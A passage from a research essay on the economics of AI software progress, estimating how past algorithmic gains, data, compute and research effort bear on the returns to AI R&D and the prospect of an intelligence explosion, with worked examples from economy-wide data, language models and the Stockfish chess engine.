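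This seems a convincing defence of the claim that φ is below 1, but it gives much weaker support for the estimated size of φ. If true growth had averaged 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, β would be about 2 and φ about −1. For φ to be positive, growth would have had to average roughly 5% a year, more than three times the measured rate, so the negative sign is fairly robust to errors in measuring output.

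Errors in measuring research effort also affect these estimates. Dividing spending by wages assumes that an extra researcher is as productive as the average one. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who question this. If a growing profession takes in less productive people, effective effort has risen by less than measured effort, and the estimate of φ is too low. Bloom and colleagues count unmeasured inputs, such as knowledge from other fields, as part of research productivity. This would exaggerate the decline in productivity only if those inputs had grown more slowly than the measured ones.

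More recent data from American factories suggest the opposite. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census records from 1976 to 2018 and found that a given percentage increase in a manufacturer's research was associated with a larger productivity gain in later years than in earlier ones. They conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find. However, they estimated the return to research across firms, which could rise even if the economy as a whole needs more research to sustain the same growth, because one firm's gain may come partly from overtaking its rivals.

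### More products or better ones?

The product-line models, which economists call second-wave endogenous growth models, offer a different explanation of the same history. In these models, "vertical" innovation makes an existing product better or cheaper to produce, and "horizontal" innovation adds new products. As the population grows, new products absorb the extra researchers, and each product keeps improving at a constant percentage rate.

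Bloom and colleagues' case studies seem to refute this, because progress on individual products has taken more and more researchers. But according to Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Aghion and coauthors (2025) argue that the case studies don't settle the matter. Once a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. Research productivity would then fall for every product that economists follow over a long period, but stay constant for the economy as a whole. Guzey and colleagues similarly point out that a study of progress in vacuum tubes would have missed the transistor.

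Trammell raises a problem for the models. Suppose an economy has 100 products that each improve by 2% a year. If it drops half of them and moves the researchers to the other half, each remaining product has twice as many researchers and improves by 4% a year. Dropping half of those raises the rate to 8%. The economy loses variety, but the models assume that large enough quantities of the remaining goods can make up for this. The models therefore imply that an economy could produce infinite output in almost no time by shrinking its range of products fast enough.

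Trammell acknowledges that practical obstacles would prevent that. But almost all the models still imply that concentrating research on fewer products would bring huge gains, and any country or large firm could have tried it. Trammell thinks it is possible but implausible that everyone has missed such an opportunity.

Young's 1998 model, the earliest of these, is the exception. In it, φ is 1, but adding researchers to a single product hardly speeds up its improvement. Trammell describes progress as growing roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. By that formula, going from a thousand researchers to a million raises the rate of progress by only about 36%, so concentrating research on fewer products would achieve little.

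Young's model is harder to rule out than its successors. It attributes the historical record to an extreme form of stepping on toes rather than rising difficulty, and it fits the chip data, where φ approaches 1 as λ approaches 0. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per unit of research. He also mentions rising bureaucracy, which Patrick Collison, a founder of the "progress studies" movement, has suggested as an explanation. If bureaucracy explains part of the decline, estimates of φ that attribute all of it to the stock of ideas are too low.

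### Applying the estimates to AI

The economy-wide φ of about −2 comes from the longest record, but it is not a reliable estimate for AI software. Its value depends on how quickly total factor productivity grows, and algorithmic efficiency has grown far faster. Productivity in the American economy roughly tripled in seventy years, whereas the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. The same decline in research productivity would imply a very different β for each.

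Computer chips are a closer comparison, because their performance also improved exponentially and engineers could measure it directly. But chipmakers spent decades shrinking one basic component, the transistor, while AI developers have combined changes to network designs, training methods and data. Easy gains could run out sooner in one field than in the other, so estimates for AI need data on AI algorithms.

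Those data also need a different measure of effort. Dividing a research budget by wages makes sense when most of the money pays for people, but AI laboratories also spend heavily on experimental compute. Erdil and colleagues warn that a study of software could leave out this input. If compute has grown faster than the number of researchers, counting only researchers understates the growth in effort and makes φ look higher than it is. Erdil and colleagues add that the choice between a narrow and a broad measure matters most in a new field, where the number of people working on the leading projects can grow quickly from a small base.

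## How much algorithmic progress has there been, and does it depend on scale?

By most estimates, the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to ten each year. But much of that fall may come from better training data and a few discoveries that become more valuable as developers train with more compute. If so, the measured growth of A partly reflects growth in compute, which makes φ harder to infer.

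### Measuring A

The most direct way to measure A is to train old and new designs to the same score and compare the compute they need. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), using the score of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, as their standard. By 2019, newer designs could match that score with a 44th of the compute, so A had doubled about every 15 months.

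It would cost too much to retrain hundreds of language models, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to results that developers had already reported. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predict standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size N and the amount of training text D. They then let both quantities become more effective over time:

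loss = a / (N e^(gt))^p + b / (D e^(ht))^q

Here t is the publication date, and a, b, p and q are constants. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the difference counts as the effect of better algorithms. The equation expresses this improvement as the extra size and text that the older design would have needed to reach the same loss. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so A grows at the rate g + h.

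On this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that the pace changed over the period, but they had too little data to detect a modest change.

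The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, accepts the criticism in a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI and says true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Another reason for caution is that the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

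### Newer estimates

The 2024 study measures how well language models predict text, which is only part of what people want from them. It leaves out gains from "post-training", in which developers improve a model after it has learned to predict text, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. Newer estimates measure performance on practical tasks instead.

A single test can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore combines many tests into one scale. It estimates the benefit of extra compute from models that share a training recipe, and treats the rest of the improvement as algorithmic. Among models with the best algorithms at each date, algorithmic efficiency (A) grew about 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold.

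In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill and colleagues instead measured progress with the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They divided the growth rate of the time horizon by the horizon's elasticity with respect to compute, which gives the growth in compute that would have produced the same improvement without better algorithms. They then subtracted the actual growth in training compute, which left growth in A of about 3.5-fold a year.

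Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI essay is 10-fold a year once post-training is included. But one comparison he gives suggests a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

Algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to run a model after training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to costs because any company can download them and sell access.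 They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year due to algorithms.

| What researchers measured | Growth in A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Many tests combined, best algorithms only | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| METR time horizon | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho's judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
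| Compute to run a model, at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |

The ranges overlap, so the estimates don't contradict each other. But the ranges are too wide to show much more than rapid progress, and any value of φ calculated by dividing these rates by the growth in research effort will be at least as uncertain.

The last row measures a different A from the others, and its rate depends heavily on the level of performance. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the price of reaching a GPQA score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. One possible reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. One view in a discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* is that small models keep improving because the large models they learn from keep improving,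 in which case cheaper use depends on ever larger training runs. The opposing view is that distillation would not produce such a large and continuing gain.

### Rebuilding the old designs

Fitted trends can't show which discoveries produced the progress. To look for them, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues built language models with and without the main innovations of the period (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

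They began with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, saved the most compute, a factor of 1.87. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, saved a factor of 1.67, and a better way of representing word order saved a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the learning rate made less than a 5% difference.

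These gains overlapped. When the researchers reversed four improvements at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate effects would give 3.55. They compare reversing one improvement alone to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

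The full modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Adding published estimates for innovations the experiments didn't cover, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

But the tests used very little compute, so Gundlach and colleagues next trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer improved faster with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the loss used in the first comparison, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. We calculate from their fitted curves that each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. An early transformer and a modern one, however, improved at almost the same rate, so most of the later refinements seem to help by a similar factor at any scale.

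Rebalancing model size and training data also helped more at larger scales. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, and DeepMind's 2022 result corrected this. The two recipes give similar results with the amounts of compute that OpenAI tested, but DeepMind's does better with larger amounts.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023:

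| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Innovations with the same benefit at any scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. In an earlier abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930-fold, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. The current total works out to growth of about 2.1-fold a year and is about a sixth of the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data or innovations missing from the study might explain the difference.

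The total is very uncertain. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 operations, and at less than that for the LSTM, so the result extrapolates the trends to more than 10,000 times as much compute. Varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations.

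The share could even be too low. The study assumes mixture of experts gives a 2-fold efficiency gain at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains, both of which grew with compute.

### When algorithms and compute don't simply multiply

Economic models of AI progress usually assume that capability depends on "effective compute", the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute T:

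effective compute = A × T

On this assumption, a discovery that doubles A is worth the same to a student with one chip as to a company with a hundred thousand. The retraining results suggest otherwise. An extreme alternative is that a better algorithm helps only if compute keeps up with it:

effective compute = min(A, T) × T

Here A and T are on a common scale, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. The formulas can give very different results:

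| A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 800 | 100 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

In the second row, researchers have doubled A, but under the extreme formula this brings no benefit because compute hasn't grown. In the third row, doubling the compute quadruples effective compute, even though researchers have discovered nothing new. An observer who believed the usual formula would conclude that algorithms had become twice as good.

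When compute grows tenfold, the benefit of existing algorithms stays the same under the usual formula and grows tenfold under the extreme one, as long as A is large enough. The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM falls between these extremes, growing by a factor of about 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues use the usual formula but warn that if progress depends on scale, improving algorithms by 1% may no longer have the same effect on capability as adding 1% more compute.

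This matters for φ because growing compute can look like a spillover from past discoveries. In one example, Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers training the same modern design every year with steadily more compute. The design's efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer without mixture of experts.

Suppose an economist used the LSTM comparison to estimate φ, and the number of researchers was constant. Constant effort would appear to produce constant percentage growth, so the economist would estimate a φ of 1 even though nobody had discovered anything. If the economist counted experimental compute as part of research effort, and it had grown along with training compute, some of the apparent spillover would be counted as a return to effort instead, and the estimate of φ would be lower. But we still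 couldn't use it to work out how fast A would grow if compute stopped growing.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a rough estimate of progress with compute held fixed: a 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year, for models trained with about 10^18 operations. Records from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible suggest a similar rate. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so there were few other large discoveries at that scale.

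However, past algorithms have kept contributing to progress after their discovery. In a 2026 essay, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han point out that much research on model design has made larger training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Past discoveries help later ones in this way, but measuring compute saved at a fixed level of performance leaves out most of this benefit.

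More compute may also make new ideas easier to find. Forethought describes each increase in scale as opening a new pool of possible improvements. An algorithm that barely beats a well-tuned alternative in a small experiment may beat it by much more in a large one, where the improvement takes less skill to recognize. If compute stopped growing, researchers would be limited to the current pool. This is a reason to expect a lower φ at fixed compute than in the historical record, although the next pool could be richer than the earlier ones.

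Scale can't explain all of the progress, though. Ho notes in the Epoch AI essay that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

### Is most of the progress better data?

The usual measures of A count any saving in compute as algorithmic, including savings from better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of the total. He notes that Qwen3, from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. He says the main difference is that Qwen3's developers trained it on much more text, including a lot of synthetic text (text written by other models) aimed at the skills that tests measure.

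Ho finds this plausible, partly because changes in model design seem too small to explain such fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10-fold a year implies a nearly million-fold gain in efficiency, but their designs are not very different. Distillation shows how data can save large amounts of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from, with only 3% of the training compute. But Ho isn't sure that data explains the whole gap, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

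Millidge suggested training old and new designs on both old and new data. Patel and Han did this with one public design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 operations of training compute, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. When they changed both, progress was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two gains seem to overlap.

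Their result supports Millidge's claim for small models, but it may not hold for the largest ones. A small model has limited capacity, so removing useless text helps it a great deal. A large model can learn from lower-quality text too, and heavy filtering may leave it with too little training data. Patel and Han also chose tests in ordinary English, which suit some datasets better than others. A dataset with more computer code and scientific papers scored badly, perhaps because the tests hardly covered those subjects.

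Gundlach thinks the importance of data quality is overstated. The researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest version of GPT-2 on one test using fewer than 30 billion words or word pieces of training text, while the original had probably processed about 100 billion. But Karpathy used fresh text instead of repeating the same text many times, as OpenAI had. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, saved a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. The rest came from using data more effectively, which is closer to what people usually mean by algorithmic improvement. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialized tests, such as advanced mathematics.

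For φ, the source of the better data matters more than the exact share of progress it accounts for. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. This kind of filtering, like removing duplicated text, is a clear case of fishing out. If most past gains came from filtering, progress could slow even if researchers still had plenty of ideas for new designs.

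With synthetic data, by contrast, a better model can write better training text for its successor, so past progress helps produce further progress (the "standing on shoulders" effect). Patel and Han did not test how far this can go. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that limits on data would slow an acceleration in AI progress but probably not stop it.

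Developers can also pay for better data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-made training data, each earn around $1 billion a year in revenue, mostly from AI laboratories. That spending belongs in R. Omitting it, like omitting experimental compute, could make estimates of φ too high.

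## Can the sign be read from data on algorithms?

We can estimate the returns to research, r, from data on AI algorithms, but we usually can't determine the sign of φ. When A and research effort both grow at steady rates, many combinations of λ and φ fit the data equally well. To choose between them, we need to know λ, which measures how much parallel researchers duplicate each other's work.

### What steady growth reveals

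Let g_A be the growth rate of A and g_R the growth rate of research effort, both measured in logarithms so that equal rates mean equal numbers of doublings. The idea production function gives

g_A = δ R^λ A^(φ − 1)

Taking logarithms and tracking how each term changes over time gives

change in ln(g_A) per year = λ g_R − (1 − φ) g_A

If progress is steady, the left-hand side is zero, so the two terms on the right must be equal. Rearranging them gives

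g_A / g_R = λ / (1 − φ) = r

Erdil and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both derive this ratio. If A doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2, whatever the values of λ and φ behind it. Solving for φ gives

φ = 1 − λ/r

| r | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.5 | φ if λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

All the values in a row fit the same steady history. φ is positive exactly when λ is below r. If λ is at most 1, as economists usually assume, any r above 1 implies that φ is positive, the standing-on-shoulders case. If r is below 1, φ can have either sign. At r = 0.5, past discoveries make later ones harder if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, but easier if it raises the rate by less than 41%.

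The assumption about λ could be wrong, because researchers in a larger field can specialize and check each other's results. If these benefits outweighed the duplication, λ would exceed 1, and an r slightly above 1 would be compatible with fishing out. Erdil and colleagues' best fit for the American economy has a λ of 1.33, but the standard error is 0.82, so λ could easily be below 1.

The ratio of growth rates also misstates r when progress isn't steady. If progress is slowing, λ g_R is smaller than (1 − φ) g_A, and r is lower than the ratio. For the American economy, the ratio is 0.35, but allowing for the slowdown in productivity growth lowers the estimate of r to 0.29 if λ is 1.

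The error can be much larger in a young field. Suppose that λ and φ are both 0.5, so the true r is 1, and that effort grows by 20% a year. A will eventually grow by 20% a year as well, but if early successes make it grow by 60% a year at first, the ratio of the two growth rates starts at 3. The ratio is still 1.5 after seven years and 1.2 after fourteen. With a λ of 1 and a φ of 0, it falls towards 1 twice as fast, which is why Erdil and colleagues warn against using the ratio when λ is small. For the Stockfish chess engine, the ratio gave an r almost three times as high as their more careful estimate.

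Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that the pace of algorithmic progress in language models has changed. Cunningham and colleagues treat steady growth as a reasonable benchmark for the past, but they don't expect it to remain reasonable if AI systems start to speed up research substantially.

### Changing the units can change the sign

An earlier example showed that using the square root of A can turn a positive φ negative. More generally, suppose that we measure technology by B = A^k instead of A. When A grows by 1%, B grows by k percent, so r is k times as large for B as for A. The exponent λ stays the same, because it describes how researchers work together and not how we score their results. The spillover parameter for B is therefore

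φ for B = 1 − λ/(kr) = 1 − (1 − φ)/k

With φ = 0.5 and k = 1/3, this gives 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5.

The sign can also flip easily when progress is measured by AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and define capability as the exponential of that score. They estimate that 1% more effective compute raises capability by about 6.5%. If φ were 0 for algorithmic efficiency, it would be about 0.85 for capability with training compute held fixed. But if they had divided the index by ten before taking the exponential, the 6.5% would be 0.65% and φ would be about −0.5, even though research would be no harder.

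Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of A that eventually grows exponentially when effort does. This criterion rules out the logarithm of A, which would grow linearly, but it leaves open whether to use A, its square or its cube root, since all three would grow exponentially.

The product of r and the response of AI research labour to the chosen measure stays the same when the units change. AI research labour means the amount of research that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, so r is 2 for A, and that doubling A doubles AI research labour. The response is then 1 and the product is 2. For B, the cube root of A, r is 2/3. B doubles when A rises eightfold, which raises AI research labour eightfold, or by three doublings. The response is therefore 3, and the product is again 2.

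*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about its own model. Technology has no natural units in that model, so data can't determine its exponents individually, but they can determine this product. We can measure the product by dividing growth in AI research labour per chip by growth in research effort, without choosing a scale for technology. Cunningham and colleagues split the response into two steps, from algorithmic efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort. Rescaling capability makes one step larger and the other smaller in the same proportion.

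### Fitting the equation to a noisy record

Dividing two growth rates is the simplest of the four methods that Erdil and colleagues compare. With a longer record, researchers can use linear regression to relate the logarithm of each year's growth rate to the logarithms of A and of research effort. The coefficients are estimates of −β and λ, and φ is 1 − β. This method fails if A falls or stands still, because the growth rate is then negative or zero and has no logarithm. Measured productivity in the United States, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983.

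A third method, maximum likelihood, adds random shocks to the equation and finds the exponents that make the actual history most probable. It can account for setbacks and sudden leaps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish's programmers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. But researchers have to choose how to model the shocks, and Erdil and colleagues found that a seemingly small change in how the shocks depend on effort could substantially change the estimates of λ, β and r.

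A and research effort tend to rise together, and no statistical method can solve this problem, because a regression can separate two influences only if they don't always move together. If both grow at perfectly steady rates, their logarithms are straight lines, and the data contain information about r but not about λ or φ individually.

The American economy comes close to this extreme. The correlation between log productivity and log research effort is 0.974, so 67 years of data distinguish λ from β about as well as three uncorrelated observations would. Erdil and colleagues estimate a β of 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, which implies a φ of −4.4 with the same standard error. Their estimate of r is much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, once they exclude the unrealistic cases where more research slows progress.

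Erdil and colleagues couldn't even reject a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no influence on productivity. I doubt this is true, but the result shows how much the strongly negative φ for the whole economy depends on what economists assume about λ. They write that people who believe more researchers drove American growth must have independent reasons for believing it.

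The data on Stockfish are better. They include more than 250 measurements of the engine's strength. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. Because testing didn't rise in step with the engine's efficiency, they could estimate λ and β separately, and the effect of effort was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Even so, a model that included effort predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than one without it.

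For most kinds of AI software, researchers have only one average growth rate. The equation has three unknowns (δ, λ and φ), so they would need at least four measurements of A even if the data contained no noise. Erdil and colleagues therefore use a fourth method, Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their initial 90% range for r was 0.03 to 38. In each of the four fields they studied, a single growth rate narrowed this range so that its top was between 3 and 13 times its bottom. For λ, the top was still more than 20 times the bottom in every field.

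These ranges also assume that the equation is correct, which one data point can't test. They are probably too narrow for that reason.

### Which way do missing inputs push the estimate?

Because r is the growth of A divided by the growth of effort, a missing input biases r only if it has grown at a different rate from the inputs that researchers count. If it has grown faster, they underestimate the growth of effort and overestimate r, while slower growth has the opposite effect. For a given λ, the error in φ has the same sign as the error in r.

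Academic research is one missing input that has probably grown more slowly. AI companies reuse published work, but a measure based on their own staff and computers leaves out the people who produced it. Suppose A and company research both double every year, while academic research grows by 10%. If λ is 1, counting only companies gives an r of 1 and a φ of 0. But if academic research matters as much as company research, total effort grows by only about 48% a year. The true r is then about 1.8 and φ is about 0.4, which means past discoveries help later ones.

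The return is lower in a forecast where companies expand their research and universities don't. In this example, doubling company research alone counts as only half a doubling of total effort, so its return is about 0.9. The original estimate of 1 was too low for research as a whole and slightly too high for company research alone.

Experimental compute has usually grown faster than staff, so leaving it out makes estimates of r and φ too high. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar spent on compute should produce as much progress as the last dollar spent on staff. A 1% increase in an input that takes up two-thirds of the budget should then matter twice as much as a 1% increase in one that takes up a third. The weights are wrong if the company misjudges the value of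 its inputs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a different way to count compute. As released models get larger, researchers may need larger experiments to find out what works. The paper therefore divides research compute by the compute needed to train a frontier model, which gives the number of full-size experiments a company could run. It multiplies that number by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If research compute and the compute needed to train a frontier model both triple, the number of experiments stays the same.

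The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that staff numbers double every year, that research compute and the size of training runs both triple, and that A grows 2.5-fold. With a third of the weight on staff and λ at 1, the three ways of measuring effort give these results:

| What counts as research effort | Growth in effort per year | r | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 2-fold | 1.3 | 0.24 |
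| Staff and experimental compute | 2.6-fold | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Staff and number of full-size experiments | 1.3-fold | 4.0 | 0.75 |

The estimate of φ is positive when only staff are counted, slightly negative when compute is added, and strongly positive after adjusting for the size of experiments. So counting only staff could bias the estimate up or down, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

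Research done by AI systems is a more recent omission from measures of effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They left AI systems' work out of their own calculation, partly because they don't know how much companies spend on it and partly because their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. But anyone who combines recent progress with a count of human researchers will miss much of the growth in effort and overestimate r.

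Mismatched dates cause similar problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides growth in efficiency, measured partly between April 2024 and November 2025, by growth in laboratory staff since late 2022. The paper acknowledges the mismatch. Errors in A matter as much as errors in effort. On a logarithmic scale, 10-fold annual growth is 3.3 times as fast as 2-fold growth, so choosing one figure over the other changes r by the same factor.

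Companies could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing more data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that policymakers consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. These reports would improve estimates of r, but researchers couldn't use them to estimate λ and φ separately unless the amounts spent also changed in an informative way.

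### What would separate λ from φ?

Changes in research effort are most informative when they are unrelated to how promising the research looks. Companies may hire more people because they expect a breakthrough. A regression would then attribute progress to the new staff that would have happened anyway, making the estimate of λ too high and, for a given r, the estimate of φ too low. If funders instead send more money to fields that have stalled, the bias runs the other way.

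Economists usually deal with this by looking for an "instrument", something that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. For example, a fire at a chip factory might reduce the number of experiments without affecting which ideas remain to be found. Erdil and colleagues couldn't find a suitable instrument with enough data for Stockfish.

To see what such an event could reveal, suppose that research effort has been doubling every year and that r is 1. An unexpected donation then doubles effort overnight, and it keeps doubling every year from the higher level. Two pairs of exponents that fitted the earlier record equally well now make different predictions:

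| Effect of the donation | λ = 1, φ = 0 | λ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate change in the growth rate of A | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| A after one year, relative to the old trend | 1.50 times | 1.26 times |
| A after two years | 1.75 times | 1.46 times |
| A after five years | 1.97 times | 1.80 times |
| A in the long run | 2 times | 2 times |

Researchers could estimate λ from the immediate jump, and then φ from how quickly the extra growth fades. In the long run, the two cases look the same again, because r determines how far A eventually rises. The predicted values of A never differ by more than about 20%. Current estimates of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to detect that difference, so a natural experiment would help only if researchers could measure A much more accurately.

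A company could instead run an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute, so that more promising projects would not tend to get more resources. They mainly want to find out how well staff and compute can replace each other, but teams that received more of both would also provide an estimate of λ.

They acknowledge that such a trial would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI systems in place of human staff. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expected to progress 1.5 times as fast with twice as much of both, λ would be about 0.58. Combined with an r of 1, that implies a φ of about 0.4. The managers would be guessing, and they have reasons to exaggerate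 what a bigger budget would achieve.

Trials within one company could also overestimate λ for the field, because a growing team may duplicate little of its own work while repeating more of what rival companies are doing in secret. In that case, φ would be higher than the trials suggest.

Another experiment would vary A and hold effort fixed, which would measure φ without an estimate of λ. A company could give AI systems identical research budgets, start some from a current training method and others from one that is several years old, and compare how much each group improves its method. But today's AI systems were trained on text describing the discoveries made in between. The group with the old method could quickly reproduce them, so progress from the old starting point would look easier than it was, and the estimate of φ would be too low.

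## What do estimates for chess, vision and language models imply?

Most estimates for AI and related software imply that φ is positive but below 1. Past algorithmic progress has probably helped researchers make further discoveries, but each percentage gain has taken more effort than the last. For chess, φ could be positive or negative if λ is unknown, but the one direct estimate is positive. For language models, r falls by half when computing power counts as research effort, which weakens the evidence.

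### Chess

The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish. To use them, Erdil and colleagues had to convert playing strength into a measure of efficiency. Chess engines have Elo ratings, which indicate how often one should beat another. An engine plays better when it has longer to calculate, and Stockfish's developers publish how many rating points the extra time adds. On the scale Erdil and colleagues used, doubling the engine's speed adds 99 points. A version that gains 99 points can therefore match its predecessor with half the computation, which means A has doubled.

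By this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, while the number of tests on its shared platform grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. The full model, which follows the engine's progress version by version, gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio is too high because Stockfish was improving faster than the growth in testing could sustain. If testing kept growing by 23% a year, the fitted exponents imply that efficiency growth would eventually slow to about 19% a year.

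An r of 0.83 implies mild fishing out (φ = −0.20) if λ is 1, but standing on shoulders (φ = 0.40) if λ is 0.5. Only the Stockfish data can help choose between them. Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 0.39, which means that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%. They estimate a β of 0.48, so φ is about 0.52, with a standard error of 0.07. On these figures, r is low because extra testing adds little, even though past improvements make later ones easier.

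The small standard error doesn't include uncertainty about the measure of effort. Counting tests leaves out the people who think of the changes, as well as research on other programs. For example, the small neural network behind Stockfish's large improvement in 2020 came from computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. If this outside work grew more slowly than testing did, the true r is higher than 0.83.

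Researchers disagree about how much weight chess deserves. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to the chess engine Stockfish because its data are the best. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers image recognition more relevant than chess to the most advanced AI.

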